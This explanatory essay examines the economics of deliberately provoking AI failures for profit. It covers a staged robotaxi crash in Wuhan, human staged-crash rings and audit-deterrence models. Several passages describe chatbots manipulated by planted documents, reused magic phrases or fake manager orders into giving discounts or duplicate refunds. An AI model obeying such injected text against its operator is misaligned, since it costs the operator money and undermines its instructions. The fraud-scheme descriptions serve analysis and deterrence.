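# Profiting from AI failures: the economics of deliberate triggering and how to limit it

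## What deliberate triggering is

Deliberate triggering means creating conditions that lead an artificial intelligence (AI) system to make an error, in order to gain from it. The gain can be an insurance payment, a refund, a discount, a trading profit or a legal settlement. The company that runs the system, called the operator, usually bears the cost. The practice resembles an older one in which people stage crashes with human drivers and claim compensation. Few cases involving AI systems have been documented so far. One comes from the Chinese city of Wuhan, where the technology company Baidu runs driverless taxis under the name Apollo Go.

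On 5 August 2025 an Apollo Go car began to change lanes on a road in Wuhan's Hongshan district. A taxi driver behind it had room to give way but accelerated and hit it, damaging both vehicles. He had done the same to another Apollo Go car on 23 July and collected 1,900 yuan (about $265). The two crashes together involved 3,900 yuan. According to 张, 熊 and 梅 (2025), in the *Hubei Daily* report *武汉交管部门破获首个针对无人驾驶汽车“碰瓷”案*, this was the city's first case of *pengci* (staging an accident to extract money) against a driverless vehicle.

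Police investigators compared the two crashes and found that before each one the taxi had tailed the robotaxi and kept close to it as it prepared to change lanes. With the help of forensic examiners, they then retrieved the robotaxi's logs, which record what the car sensed, decided and did. The logs showed that the robotaxi had detected the taxi behind it and kept a safe distance, while the taxi sped up and took no reasonable step to avoid the crash. The police revoked the original finding of fault and held the taxi driver wholly responsible. They fined him 2,000 yuan and suspended his licence for three months.

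张 and colleagues do not say whom the first finding blamed, but it was most likely the robotaxi. In 新华社's *拍案丨警惕碰瓷新套路* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua on the same trick played on human motorists in Guangzhou, a suspect explains that the driver who changes lanes nearly always bears full responsibility, so the scheme is more or less sure to pay. The fine in Wuhan barely exceeded the first payout. The suspension was probably the heavier penalty for a man who drives for a living. The Guangzhou fraudsters put a driver's lost earnings at 300 to 500 yuan a day, and at 300 yuan, three months of daily work come to about 27,000 yuan.

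### How a lane change became a payment

A driverless car repeats the same cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) detect the car's surroundings, and satellite positioning helps place the car on a map. Software turns these signals into a list of objects, each with a position and a speed, and predicts where each will be over the next few seconds. A planner chooses a path that makes progress, obeys the traffic rules and stays clear of the predicted positions, and the car steers and brakes to follow it.

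Any such planner has to make assumptions about how other people will drive. One that expected every driver behind it to speed up into the gap would never change lanes in city traffic. *From Ambiguity to Precision* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that traffic law also relies on phrases such as "not impede", which people interpret easily but engineers find hard to turn into instructions for a vehicle. To change lanes, a robotaxi needs some threshold for how much room counts as not impeding the car behind, and a driver who has watched enough of these cars can learn roughly what that threshold is.

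The other half of the mechanism is liability insurance, which covers what a policyholder owes to other people. If a robotaxi is at fault in a crash, the operator's insurer pays the other driver in the operator's place, up to the policy limit, even though that driver has no contract with the insurer. Payment therefore depends almost entirely on the finding of fault. In Guangzhou, according to 新华社, the insurer sends sums of up to 2,000 yuan straight to the other driver's account, while larger claims go through commercial cover and a repair shop. The first Wuhan payment was just under 2,000 yuan, which may be a coincidence, since a light scrape costs about that much to repair anyway.

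Operators do not always buy an insurance policy. On the California DMV's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle*, they can list an insurer, a surety bond (another company's guarantee that it will pay) or a certificate of self-insurance, which means the operator pays from its own funds. In each case a solvent party backs the claim, which is attractive to a fraudster. The British consumer organisation Which? reports that scammers target commercial vehicles most often because they believe companies contest claims less readily than private motorists do. A robotaxi is a commercial vehicle with no driver to argue at the roadside, but it records the whole encounter, as it did in the Wuhan case.

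### Error, intent and payoff

Deliberate triggering requires a system that errs under some condition, a person who brings about that condition on purpose, and a payoff channel, which is the way that person makes money from the failure.

A system with an excellent average record can still make a repeatable error, which is all someone needs to trigger a failure deliberately. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), a study by an insurers' research institute, found that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers across four American cities. The study counted only crashes of the sort people normally report to the police. A month before it appeared, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars, some of which had driven past closed ramps into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled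 over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026).

With a chatbot, the condition is a piece of text. Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots, to continue text a fragment at a time, and then train it further to follow instructions. In a shop's chatbot, the model receives a single sequence of text that starts with the operator's standing instructions ("help customers, never go below list price"), followed by the customer's message and perhaps a document the model has looked up. Training teaches the model to rank the operator's instructions above the rest, but this is a learned tendency that a cleverly worded message or a planted document can sometimes override. If the model works as an agent that can issue refunds or send payments, its mistake can become a transaction before any employee sees it.

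A workable test of whether an AI system has erred is what a competent person would have done in its place with the same information. A sales clerk would not sell a new car for a dollar because a customer worded the request cleverly, so a chatbot that agrees to do so has erred. The Wuhan case is harder to judge. The robotaxi had seen the taxi and left it enough room. A careful human driver might have abandoned the lane change when the taxi surged forward, but the published findings do not show whether there was time. If there was not, the robotaxi drove properly, and the people who first found it at fault made the mistake.

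The Wuhan crashes were certainly staged collisions, meaning real crashes that someone involved arranged to claim compensation. They count as triggering in the strict sense only if the car made an error, and nobody has shown that it did. They are still relevant here because the driver timed them by how the car behaved and was paid through the same channel as he would have been for a robotaxi error. Better evidence protected Baidu, whereas better driving software would not have helped if the car made no mistake.

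Intent separates the triggerer from someone who is merely careless. In July 2024 another Baidu robotaxi in Wuhan touched a pedestrian who was reportedly crossing against the light. ABC News' *A driverless car hits a person crossing against the light in China* reports the company's statement that the car had moved off on green and that a hospital found no obvious external injuries. The pedestrian contributed to the accident, but nothing suggests that he or she wanted to be hit. A claimant is anyone who asks for money because of a failure, and an honest victim is a claimant who was harmed by the failure and did not bring it about on purpose. A careless person can therefore be an honest victim, as this pedestrian would have been had he or she claimed. So can people caught up in a failure that no outsider caused. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026)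 describes one such case, in which a suspected system failure left several of the cars standing in the middle of the road one evening in March 2026.

### Pranks, hacking and other neighbours

Many people provoke AI systems without making any money from it. In July 2025, Riley Walz, a San Francisco software engineer, gathered 50 people at dusk near what he called the city's longest dead-end street, where they all ordered a Waymo at once and nobody got in. *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025) reports that the cars left after about ten minutes and that Waymo eventually stopped all rides within two blocks until the morning. Waymo charged each participant a $5 no-show fee (SFist, 2025), so the group paid about $250 in total. The group created the condition deliberately and the service did break down, but there was no payoff channel. There would have been one if a rival taxi firm had organised the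 same thing to pick up the stranded customers.

The same gap appears in two cruder examples. *美国男子伸脚、跳跃 反复逼停无人驾驶出租车* (2026), a short item on the Shenzhen news site 深圳新闻网, describes a man in Austin who sticks out his foot and jumps about in front of a Tesla Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, until it stops in the road with its hazard lights on. Protesters in San Francisco have immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods, a tactic that Fortune (2024) traces to a campaign against letting the companies expand. The protesters wanted a political result, not a payment. These episodes still matter to the economics because they show how little skill it can take to produce a failure.

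Vandalism doesn't depend on an error by the AI. When a crowd in San Francisco destroyed a Waymo in February 2024, the car's software didn't affect the outcome, since the same attack would have done as much damage to a parked van.

A hacker obtains access that the operator never gave, for instance to a car's control units or the cloud service behind it, whereas a triggerer uses inputs that the operator leaves open to everybody, such as the road in front of the cameras or the box where customers type. Press coverage tends to confuse the two. In Walz's prank, 50 people ordered a taxi through the app, and each order was unremarkable on its own. Walz still called it a "DDoS", after the attack in which many computers flood a server with requests, and Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street*, uses it to illustrate the weak cyber defences of robotaxis.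 The prank was an example of lawful-looking manipulation, an act that breaks no visible rule when seen alone, such as braking, placing a box by the road or typing a request, and security measures that keep intruders out do little against it.

Two kinds of insurance fraud also resemble deliberate triggering, and one is claiming for an event that never happened. The U.S. Department of Justice describes a San Francisco man who insured an undrivable car in June 2018 and, five months later, claimed with a partner for a fake accident. The insurer, unaware that it had covered a wreck, paid about $27,000. *Insurance fraud Crash for Cash 86 charged*, by the British law firm CMS, lists claims for accidents that never occurred alongside the practice of forcing an innocent driver into a real crash. The insurance trade calls both "crash for cash", but they are very different problems for an AI operator.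 The operator can use a robotaxi's log to refute an invented collision, since it will show an empty road, but the log will confirm that a triggered collision happened.

The other is claim padding, which IFB's *Background on Insurance Fraud* (2019) defines as inflating actual claims. For example, a passenger who bruises a knee in a genuine robotaxi crash might claim the cost of a hip replacement. The passenger is a real victim of the crash but is lying about the injury. Padding and triggering can also occur together, since someone who arranges a crash has an incentive to exaggerate the damage.

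Paid security testing is the most instructive related practice, because it meets all three conditions if they are read literally. Companies hire testers to make their systems fail, or offer a reward, known as a bug bounty, to any outsider who reports a way to do so. The tester provokes an error on purpose and earns money from it. But the operator has agreed to this in advance, sets the terms, and pays to learn about the error so that it can repair the fault. The payoff condition must therefore also require that the money come from someone who has not freely agreed to pay for the failure.

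### Three hard cases

The driver in the Wuhan case accelerated. If a driver instead holds his speed when a robotaxi cuts in too sharply, lets it hit him although he could brake, and then claims compensation, that is not triggering as defined here, however unattractive it may be, because he only failed to prevent a crash that the robotaxi's own mistake set up. Many legal systems have a milder tool for such conduct, comparative fault, which reduces compensation by the claimant's share of the blame. The conduct becomes triggering if he went looking for the mistake. A driver who follows robotaxis for an hour, stays where they are likely to merge and then fails to brake has deliberately supplied what the mistake needed to become a crash, a car that will not yield. In a single crash, he may look exactly like an honest driver with slow reactions. The Wuhan investigators had a second crash to compare,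 and evidence of tailing before both.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a $400 jacket, and the chatbot offers it for $40. The customer realizes this must be a mistake and buys one. He has exploited an error, but he is not a triggerer because he did not create the condition for it. Whether he may keep the jacket, or has even committed fraud, is a legal question. The next day he returns, types the same words because he knows what they do, and orders ten jackets. This time he is a triggerer, solely because of what he knew when he typed, and the two transcripts might be identical.

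Haggling makes this case harder, because an operator that lets its chatbot bargain has invited customers to ask for more than it wants to give. Pressing for a discount is ordinary commerce as long as the customer wants a concession that the operator might make. It becomes triggering when the customer tries to cause a malfunction, for example by pasting in a fake order from the manager. Reasonable people would disagree about how to classify much of the behaviour in between, and no wording of the definition will remove that disagreement.

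The last case is an independent tester who finds a phrase that makes a refund agent pay out twice, and sells it. If the operator buys it under a published bounty, the sale is security testing. If a stranger buys it and uses it to collect refunds, the stranger is the triggerer and the tester is his supplier; if the tester takes a cut of the refunds, he has joined the scheme. The tester might also demand money from the operator for keeping quiet. The operator would then be paying for the same information that a bounty would have bought, but without freely agreeing to. This meets every condition for deliberate triggering even if the tester never collects a false refund, because he provoked the error on purpose and made money from it at an unwilling party's expense.

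## How staged-collision rings work

The Wuhan taxi driver worked alone, and his first crash earned him about the cost of repairing a scrape. A ring can turn a similar collision into a claim for hundreds of thousands of dollars by adding passengers who say they are hurt, clinics that treat them and a lawyer who demands payment.

The most detailed public record of such a business comes from New Orleans, where drivers spent years deliberately hitting tractor-trailers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment for Conspiracy to Commit Mail and Wire Fraud* (2020) describes how a personal-injury lawyer, Danny Patrick Keating Jr., paid Damian Labeaud for staged crashes. Keating pleaded guilty the following year. In these cases, the driver who causes the crash is called the "slammer," and a "spotter" follows in a second car to take him away.

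On 6 June 2017 four people drove from Houma, southwest of New Orleans, to meet Labeaud at a Burger King in the city. They let him drive their Chevrolet. He looked for a truck, saw one merging onto a highway at about 12:30 and drove into it. Then he got out, told the car's owner to move into the driver's seat and left with the spotter. The owner told the police that she had been driving and that the truck had hit her. Labeaud and the spotter came back, posed as witnesses and blamed the truck driver. Once the police had finished, the four passengers met Keating at a fast-food restaurant to discuss hiring him.

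The change of drivers kept Labeaud's name out of the claim. He staged crashes for several lawyers, including at least 40 with tractor-trailers for one lawyer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Orleans Man Pleads Guilty To Conspiring To Stage Automobile Accidents*. An insurer that saw him named as the driver in even five of those crashes would have become suspicious.

### Who takes what, and who carries the risk

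Keating paid Labeaud $1,000 for each passenger in a crash with a tractor-trailer and $500 for each passenger in any other crash. He paid soon after the crash or in advance, so Labeaud got his money whether or not a claim succeeded. At times Keating had advanced so much money that he told Labeaud how many crashes Labeaud still owed him.

Keating, the lawyer, took the commercial risk. He represented about 77 people from 31 staged crashes and settled 17 of the crashes for roughly $1.5 million, keeping about $358,000 in fees. At $1,000 per passenger, buying the cases would have cost him about $77,000, less than a quarter of his fees, not counting office costs and loans to clients. He made the loans because injury claims take years and the passengers wanted cash sooner. One passenger received at least $3,450 in four cheques during 2017.

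Passengers received much less than they probably expected. Keating demanded about $1 million each for three of the four people in the 6 June crash. Those three eventually got settlement cheques for $7,500 each, and the fourth got $20,000. Including one early payment of $500, the total was $43,000. Labeaud's plea gives the same total for what his co-defendants received from this crash and another six days later, so the passengers in the later crash apparently received nothing.

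Medical treatment raises a settlement. An insurer can't observe a sore neck, so it values the injury largely from records and bills. Keating told his clients that they would probably get more if they had treatment, and he sent them to particular providers. Two people who had been in the same car in March 2017 settled for about $17,500 and $140,000. The indictment doesn't explain the gap, but a difference in treatment is the most likely reason. Surgery can raise a settlement much further. After an October 2015 crash with a truck owned by C.R. England, a large carrier, three of the four claimants had operations, and the trucking and insurance companies paid about $4.7 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Orleans Woman Sentenced for Conspiring to Stage Automobile Accident*.

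Crashes were easy to come by. Labeaud and Keating texted about them in fishing terms, and in May 2017, when Labeaud was offering more crashes than Keating could handle, Keating wrote, "Money not the issue. Processing the catch is the problem." If that was typical, arresting one slammer hurts a ring less than closing its law office or clinic, because almost anyone with a driving licence can replace the slammer.

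The passengers ride in a car that the driver deliberately crashes into a truck, and some of them later undergo surgery they don't need. They sign the police reports and testify under oath, which makes them easy to convict. One woman rode in the getaway car, climbed into the damaged car after the impact and later swore that she had been in it during the crash. Claims from the crash settled for $545,000. A judge sentenced her to 24 months in prison and ordered her to pay the full amount in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Orleans Woman Sentenced in Staged Automobile Collision Scheme* (2023).

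Medical providers have so far faced the least legal risk. As of March 2026, prosecutors in the New Orleans investigation had not criminally charged any of them. Joseph Raspanti, a local lawyer who followed the case, said in FreightWaves' *How much jail time for the Louisiana staged truck accident attorneys?* that such a charge is hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt. A doctor who operated on a patient complaining of back pain can say he believed the patient.

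### Putting the blame on the target

In most places, the driver behind is presumed to be at fault in a rear-end crash, because drivers have a duty to leave enough room to stop. The presumption is usually right, and it saves the police and insurers from investigating every minor crash. The driver behind can rebut it by showing that the car in front cut in or braked for no reason, but a driver without a camera rarely has the evidence.

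The simplest scheme is to get in front of somebody and brake. In the version that American investigators call the "swoop and squat", one car cuts in front of a second, which is full of accomplices. The second car brakes as if to avoid the first, and the victim hits it from behind. A third car may drive alongside the victim so that they can't swerve. The first car drives off, leaving the accomplices with a plausible excuse for having braked.

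Other schemes exploit the duty to give way. A driver who merges, turns or changes lanes generally has to yield to traffic already in the lane, so that driver is the one suspected of causing a collision. In three of the crashes in Keating's indictment, Labeaud picked a truck that was merging or turning. The Wuhan driver relied on the same rule when he accelerated into the path of a robotaxi that was changing lanes. A fraudster can also wave a waiting motorist into a gap, hit the car as it enters and deny having waved.

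These schemes can work even when the target drives well, as long as the visible facts fit a rule under which the target pays. If those facts are too weak, accomplices can give false witness statements. Passengers are also useful, since hardly anyone blames a passenger for a crash.

### Operation Sideswipe

By March 2026, federal prosecutors in New Orleans had charged 63 people in Operation Sideswipe, an investigation into a staged-crash scheme that they date from December 2011 to December 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Trial Jury Convicts New Orleans Personal Injury Attorneys* (2026). In 2021, Transport Topics' *Attorney Danny Keating Pleads Guilty in Staged Accidents With Trucks* put the number of staged crashes at an estimated 100. The true number may be higher, since witnesses at the 2026 trial described dozens that do not appear in any indictment.

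Recruitment spread through families. One man rode as a passenger in a staged crash in August 2015 and then recruited relatives and friends for two more in 2017, causing a loss of about $393,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Houma Man Pleads Guilty in Staged Automobile Collision Scheme*.

Most defendants pleaded guilty, and by early 2026 their sentences ranged from probation to just over four years. FreightWaves' *2 defendants in Louisiana staged accident case each get 4 years* reports that a spotter received 21 months, while a husband and wife with a larger part in the scheme received four years each. Keating, who had testified for the prosecution, waited more than five years for his sentence. *Staging 31 Big Rig Crashes Sends Man To Prison* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a judge gave him 32 months on 15 October 2026 and that he must also pay back considerably more than he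 collected. Someone who started such a scheme in 2017 would have received the fees within a year or two and been punished, if at all, nearly a decade later.

The first trial ended on 20 March 2026, when a jury convicted two more injury lawyers, Vanessa Motta and Jason Giles, and their law firms. The lawyers had paid slammers to recruit passengers and had often encouraged the passengers to have unnecessary neck and back surgery. The jury also found both lawyers guilty of witness tampering, in Motta's case over an effort to pay a witness to move to the Bahamas. *Sentencing delayed for attorneys in staged crash scheme* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that the court postponed their July sentencing.

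Cornelius Garrison, a slammer, was cooperating with the FBI. On 22 September 2020, four days after his indictment, a gunman shot him dead in his New Orleans home (FreightWaves, *Pair indicted in slaying of Louisiana staged-accident suspect who was cooperating*). Ryan Harris later pleaded guilty in connection with the murder and agreed to a 35-year sentence. Harris alleged that Sean Alfortish, a disbarred lawyer and Motta's fiancé, had set up the killing (Perlstein, 2025, *New Orleans murder defendant alleges his lawyer's fiance set up the killing*).

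In September 2026 a jury convicted Alfortish of fraud and of witness tampering, for offering Garrison $500,000 to take the blame and offering to move him abroad. The jurors could not agree on the murder charges against Alfortish and a co-defendant, so the judge declared a mistrial on those counts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Sean Alfortish for Role in Staged Collision Scheme* (2026). TrueNicks' *Alfortish Guilty of Fraud, Facing Homicide Retrial* reports that he now faces a retrial.

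The violence was extreme, but all rings share the weakness behind it, which is that members can testify against one another. A crash with four passengers, a slammer, a spotter, a recruiter and a lawyer involves eight people who could do so, as Keating and Labeaud both did. Someone using a laptop at home to talk a refund chatbot into paying out may have no accomplices, in which case investigators won't have the kind of testimony that broke the New Orleans ring.

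### Three crashes in New York

A New York case had the same structure on a smaller scale. Between August and October 2024, Jaime Huiracocha and Victor Murillo staged three crashes on highways in Brooklyn and Queens, according to the Queens District Attorney's *Two Conspirators Sentenced for Staging Car Crashes on New York City Highways*. Huiracocha followed in another car and told Murillo when and how to act. Murillo cut in front of a victim and braked. He then slid across to the passenger side while people in the back held a tarp or plastic bag over the rear window to hide him. He left in a getaway car that had pulled up in front. The remaining occupants got out and pretended to be hurt, and Huiracocha told them which clinics to visit.

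The victims were two women in cars and a man driving a tractor-trailer. In the third crash, on the Belt Parkway on 16 October, the woman behind stopped in time, so Murillo reversed the Honda into her car. Her dashcam recorded it, and the video spread widely online. Footage from the August victim's car also showed Murillo climbing out of one vehicle and into another.

The pair had promised their recruits thousands of dollars. Prosecutors have not published how much the group claimed or received in total. Both men pleaded guilty, and in August 2026 a judge sentenced Huiracocha to one to three years in prison and Murillo to two years. They had faced up to 15 years at their arraignment, according to Kost (2026), in *2 Brooklyn men sentenced for staging car crashes on NYC highways*.

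### Why trucks and ride-hailing cars

Rings choose trucks mainly for the insurance. Renee Amar, who runs Louisiana's trucking association, told FreightWaves that trucks are "big ticket target items". Federal rules require most interstate trucking firms to carry at least $750,000 of liability cover, while a Louisiana motorist needs only $15,000 per injured person. That is presumably why Keating paid twice as much per passenger for truck crashes as for other crashes.

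A truck is also easy to blame for a crash. It has large blind spots, needs a long distance to stop and can hit a car hard enough to make spinal surgery seem reasonable. Its driver may not feel a light contact and often lives in another state. Keating sued carriers from Georgia, Tennessee and Arkansas, among others, which would have to spend time and money sending a driver back to Louisiana to contest a claim.

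Ride-hailing lets a fraudster order a target car instead of searching for one. On 23 November 2024, two men were riding in a ride-hailing car in San Bernardino, California, when an accomplice deliberately hit it with another car. The passengers claimed injuries and went to hospital by ambulance. The group planned to claim against the ride-hailing driver's insurance, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Multiple individuals convicted on felony charges for orchestrating auto-fraud collision* (2025). The highway patrol first received a report of a hit-and-run. This helps such a claim because passengers can often claim on the uninsured-motorist cover for the car they were riding in when nobody can identify the other driver.

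The plan failed because the ride-hailing driver suspected that the collision was deliberate and came forward. By November 2025 four people had pleaded no contest to felony charges. One passenger received 90 days in jail, the other received 180, and a man who had been in neither car received 90. All three also got two years' probation. The driver of the other car agreed to two years in state prison. A fifth man's case was still pending.

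Robotaxis share several of these attractions. The company behind the car can afford to pay a claim, and anyone with an account can summon the car to a place and time they choose. An accomplice in the back seat is as hard to blame for the crash as a passenger in any other taxi.

Robotaxis lack other features that make 18-wheelers attractive targets. They have sensors on every side and no blind spot in which a collision could plausibly go unnoticed. Because they are cars, a light bump from one is also weaker support for a claim of spinal injury than a blow from an 18-wheeler. A robotaxi's cameras would probably catch a driver changing seats, and might read the number plate of a car that hit it and left. The passenger has also booked through an account, usually tied to a phone number and a payment card. But a robotaxi has no driver to suspect that something about the crash was odd. Somebody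 in the operator's claims department has to check the recording for anything suspicious, and for a small claim it may be cheaper to pay.

### What has reduced staging

The best-known local success against staged crashes was in Lawrence, Massachusetts, a small city notorious for them. After a 65-year-old woman died in one in September 2003, city police set up a joint task force with the state's Insurance Fraud Bureau, an investigative agency funded by insurers. Over the following years, the task force brought charges against several hundred people, including lawyers and chiropractors as well as drivers and passengers. Injury claims in the city fell sharply, and the bureau took the same approach to other Massachusetts cities.

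Staged crashes probably accounted for a large part of the drop in claims, because real injuries don't become rarer when the police start investigating lawyers. But some honest people may also have decided that a claim was no longer worth the trouble, and some rings may have moved to a nearby town. The task force's choice of targets fits what Keating wrote about processing the catch. If it had pursued only the people in the cars, the offices that paid for the crashes would have stayed open.

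A forward-facing dashcam records the car in front cutting in and braking, which gives the driver behind the evidence he needs to rebut the presumption that he was at fault. In the New York case, the camera also recorded the getaway car and the man who climbed into it. Queens prosecutors credited a victim who came forward with her video. Without it, the October crash would have been her word against that of several passengers who claimed to be injured.

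Cameras seem to worry the organizers too. Keating discussed with Labeaud how to avoid them, change the locations and vary the number of passengers. This suggests that cameras deter staging, but also that a ring will look for victims without cameras before it gives up. We can't tell from the convictions how much staging dashcams have prevented, because no case results when a fraudster sees a camera and drives on. A robotaxi's cameras are visible on its roof, which should deter people who understand what they record, but the Wuhan driver still went ahead twice.

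Louisiana has also changed its injury law, partly in response to the staged truck crashes. Such reforms change what claims are worth, including those of honest victims, so they belong with the liability rules discussed later.

### How much fraud there is

Estimates of the total loss are much less reliable than the court records. Raspanti told FreightWaves that the "implied loss" from the New Orleans scheme could exceed a billion dollars. If there were about 100 crashes, the average would be $10 million, more than twice the $4.7 million from the C.R. England crash, which was one of the largest payouts that prosecutors described. Keating's 17 settlements averaged about $88,000. Either there were far more crashes than anyone has counted, or the billion includes money that lawyers demanded and never received. The amounts demanded for Keating's clients from the 6 June crash were far higher than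 the amounts received.

National figures have the same problem on a larger scale. The Coalition Against Insurance Fraud, an alliance of insurers, consumer groups and public agencies, published the most often repeated US figure for insurance fraud, $308.6 billion a year, in 2022. It covers life, health and workers' compensation insurance as well as cars, and it adds together other people's estimates for each type of insurance, which were made by different methods. Staged crashes account for a small but unknown share of the total.

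Such totals usually come from one of two methods. Insurers count the claims that their staff marked as suspicious, or experts reread a sample of closed files and judge how many look fraudulent. In either case, researchers then scale up the result. A suspicious claim isn't necessarily fraudulent, and adjusters differ in how readily they flag one. The count of suspicious claims also rises when a company hires more investigators, even if the amount of fraud hasn't changed. Many estimates combine padded claims with staged crashes, although padding is much more common and doesn't require anyone to arrange a crash. The organizations that publish the figures often have an interest in large ones because they are asking for tougher laws or bigger budgets. These methods are also most likely to miss the most competent rings, because a well-staged crash looks genuine in the file.

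An insurer could better estimate how many collisions are staged by thoroughly investigating a random sample of claims. That is expensive, and it puts many honest people through an investigation. A robotaxi operator could do it more cheaply because it already has a recording of every crash its cars were in.

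## When triggering pays

How much checking an operator needs depends on what someone could gain or lose by deliberately triggering a failure. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. Such a person only has to respond to risks and rewards roughly as shoppers respond to prices, without calculating quickly or knowing the exact odds.

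Five quantities matter for triggering. Let s be the chance that the trigger works, so that the AI system errs and a claim can follow. Let q be the chance that somebody then exposes the claimant, G the payout, F the penalty and k the cost of trying, which he bears whatever happens. Once the trigger has worked, he receives G with probability 1 − q and pays F with probability q. An attempt therefore pays when

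s[(1 − q)G − qF] > k.

In Becker's own formula, the offender keeps his gain even if a court punishes him. But an insurer normally refuses to pay a claim it exposes as false, so the triggerer loses the payout and also suffers the penalty. *Optimal auditing with scoring* (Dionne, Giuliano and Picard, 2009) uses the same rule in its model of insurance fraud. The triggering formula also assumes that the triggerer loses only k when a trigger fails, which is reasonable if nobody punishes a driver for braking near a robotaxi that then does nothing wrong.

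Solving for q gives the break-even detection rate, the chance of being caught at which triggering stops paying:

q* = (G − k/s) / (G + F).

The taxi driver in Wuhan ran into two robotaxis for claims worth 3,900 yuan in total, so G averages 1,950 yuan. His fine was 2,000 yuan. If the trigger always works and costs nothing, q* is 1,950 divided by 3,950, or about 49%. Anyone who feared only the fine would have found the scheme worthwhile if he expected to get away with it more than about 51% of the time.

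The driver also lost his licence for three months. Becker converts every punishment into money, including the earnings a prisoner gives up, and a suspension can be converted the same way. Suppose the driver could replace a third of the roughly 27,000 yuan he might have earned by driving in those three months. The suspension then cost him 18,000 yuan, which brings F to 20,000 yuan and lowers the break-even rate to about 9%. A retired motorist with the same suspension would lose no income, so his break-even rate would stay near 49%.

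Setting k at zero overstates the scheme's profit, because the crash also damaged the taxi. A driver who leaves the dent unrepaired loses little, but one who has to repair it may spend much of the payout.

| Penalty the driver faces | Break-even rate, no repair | Break-even rate, 1,000 yuan repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 2,000 yuan | 49% | 24% |
| Fine plus 18,000 yuan of lost earnings | 9% | 4% |

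According to Becker, people with experience of the courts generally believe that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity. In his formula, a 10% rise in either has the same effect on an offender's expected income, so he inferred that offenders must like taking risks. A simpler explanation for false claims is that the expected loss from exposure is q(G + F), so raising q by 10% raises the whole loss by 10%, while raising F by 10% raises only the part due to the penalty. For someone facing only the Wuhan fine, raising the chance of detection has almost twice the effect of raising the fine by the same percentage.

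### Why some fraud survives

The chance q depends on how often the insurer investigates, which costs money. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a contract between two parties when only one of them knows what happened and the other can find out only through costly verification. They agree in advance when verification will take place. If they rule out random verification, the best insurance contract leaves small losses uncovered and requires verification of every claim for a larger loss. Townsend also showed that random checks can do better, because a claimant who might be audited has a reason to tell the truth, and the parties save the cost of the audits that don't happen.

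In his model, the parties keep to their agreement. But an insurer that has promised to audit half its claims may want to audit fewer once the claims arrive, and Picard (1996), in *Auditing claims in the insurance market with fraud*, showed that the outcome depends on whether the insurer can credibly commit to its audits. Suppose it can't, and suppose an audit costs c and always exposes a false claim. If the insurer never audited, everyone willing to lie would do so. If it audited every claim, nobody would lie and the audits would be wasted. The only stable outcome is in between, with some audits and some false claims, where neither side gains by changing what it does.

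In that equilibrium, the insurer audits a share G/(G + F) of claims, the break-even rate when k is zero, so claimants gain nothing by lying. If a share m of claims is fraudulent, an audit saves mG on average. The insurer gains nothing by auditing more or less when this saving equals the audit's cost c, so m must equal c/G. *The Impact of Insurance Fraud Detection Systems* (Schiller, 2003) sets out the same equilibrium for risk-averse claimants. Risk aversion lowers the audit rate somewhat but leaves the fraudulent share at c/G.

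When the payout is 1,950 yuan and an audit costs 200 yuan, about 10% of claims are fraudulent. A robotaxi operator already has a log of each crash, so an audit might cost only 20 yuan if software does most of the log reading. The fraudulent share would then fall to about 1%. The audit rate would stay at 49%, because it depends on the claimant's stakes and not on the cost of the audit.

Raising the penalty F from 2,000 to 20,000 yuan cuts the audit rate from 49% to 9% but leaves the fraudulent share unchanged, since the insurer responds to the extra deterrence by auditing less. Honest claimants benefit most because fewer of them are investigated.

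In this model, an audit that costs 200 yuan can't pay for itself on a 150-yuan claim, however much fraud there is. An operator whose chatbot gives small refunds has the same problem unless its checks are very cheap.

An insurer that can't commit to an audit rate can't eliminate fraud, because without fraud it would have no reason to audit. If every investigation in a year confirmed that the claimant told the truth, the claims department would look wasteful, a manager would cut its budget, and people would eventually notice that nobody was checking. *Fraudulent Claims and Nitpicky Insurers* (Bourgeon and Picard, 2012) summarises the theoretical result that, in the simplest models, an insurer should deter fraud completely if it can bind itself to an audit rate whatever the audits find, but will always face some fraud otherwise.

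For a thousand honest claims, with the Wuhan fine and audits costing 200 yuan each, a committed insurer spends about 99,000 yuan on audits and pays no false claims. An uncommitted insurer loses about 223,000 yuan to audits and undetected fraud combined.

Insurers have some partial remedies. Bourgeon and Picard list a reputation for toughness, an independent investigator and an agency that several insurers share. Schiller doubts that the last two work everywhere, because an insurer can renegotiate its contract with the investigator, and companies competing on price have trouble funding a common agency in advance. A robotaxi operator could instead build the check into its software, so that a program compares every claim with the log before anyone approves payment. The main cost is then building the program. Switching it off later saves almost nothing, so the operator's promise to keep checking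 is believable.

Bourgeon and Picard also describe a remedy that costs honest claimants money. An insurer that searches each audited claim for a clause that lets it cut the payment can profit from an audit even when the claimant is truthful, so it keeps auditing when fraud is rare. A thesis summarised in Institut Louis Bachelier's *How effective is the fight against insurance fraud?* similarly finds that the possibility of wrongly penalising a policyholder makes the threat of an audit credible. That possibility may also deter policyholders with genuine losses from claiming.

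### When an audit can miss

The assumption that an audit always exposes fraud is more reasonable for invented crashes than for triggered ones, because the log of a triggered crash shows that the other driver accelerated but not why. Suppose a full audit exposes only 40% of triggered crashes. An insurer that audits every claim then detects 40% of them, which is below the 49% needed to deter someone who faces only the Wuhan fine. If he would also lose 18,000 yuan of earnings, auditing about 22% of claims is enough. Penalties therefore matter more when intent is hard to prove, but heavier penalties also do more harm to honest drivers whom investigators misjudge.

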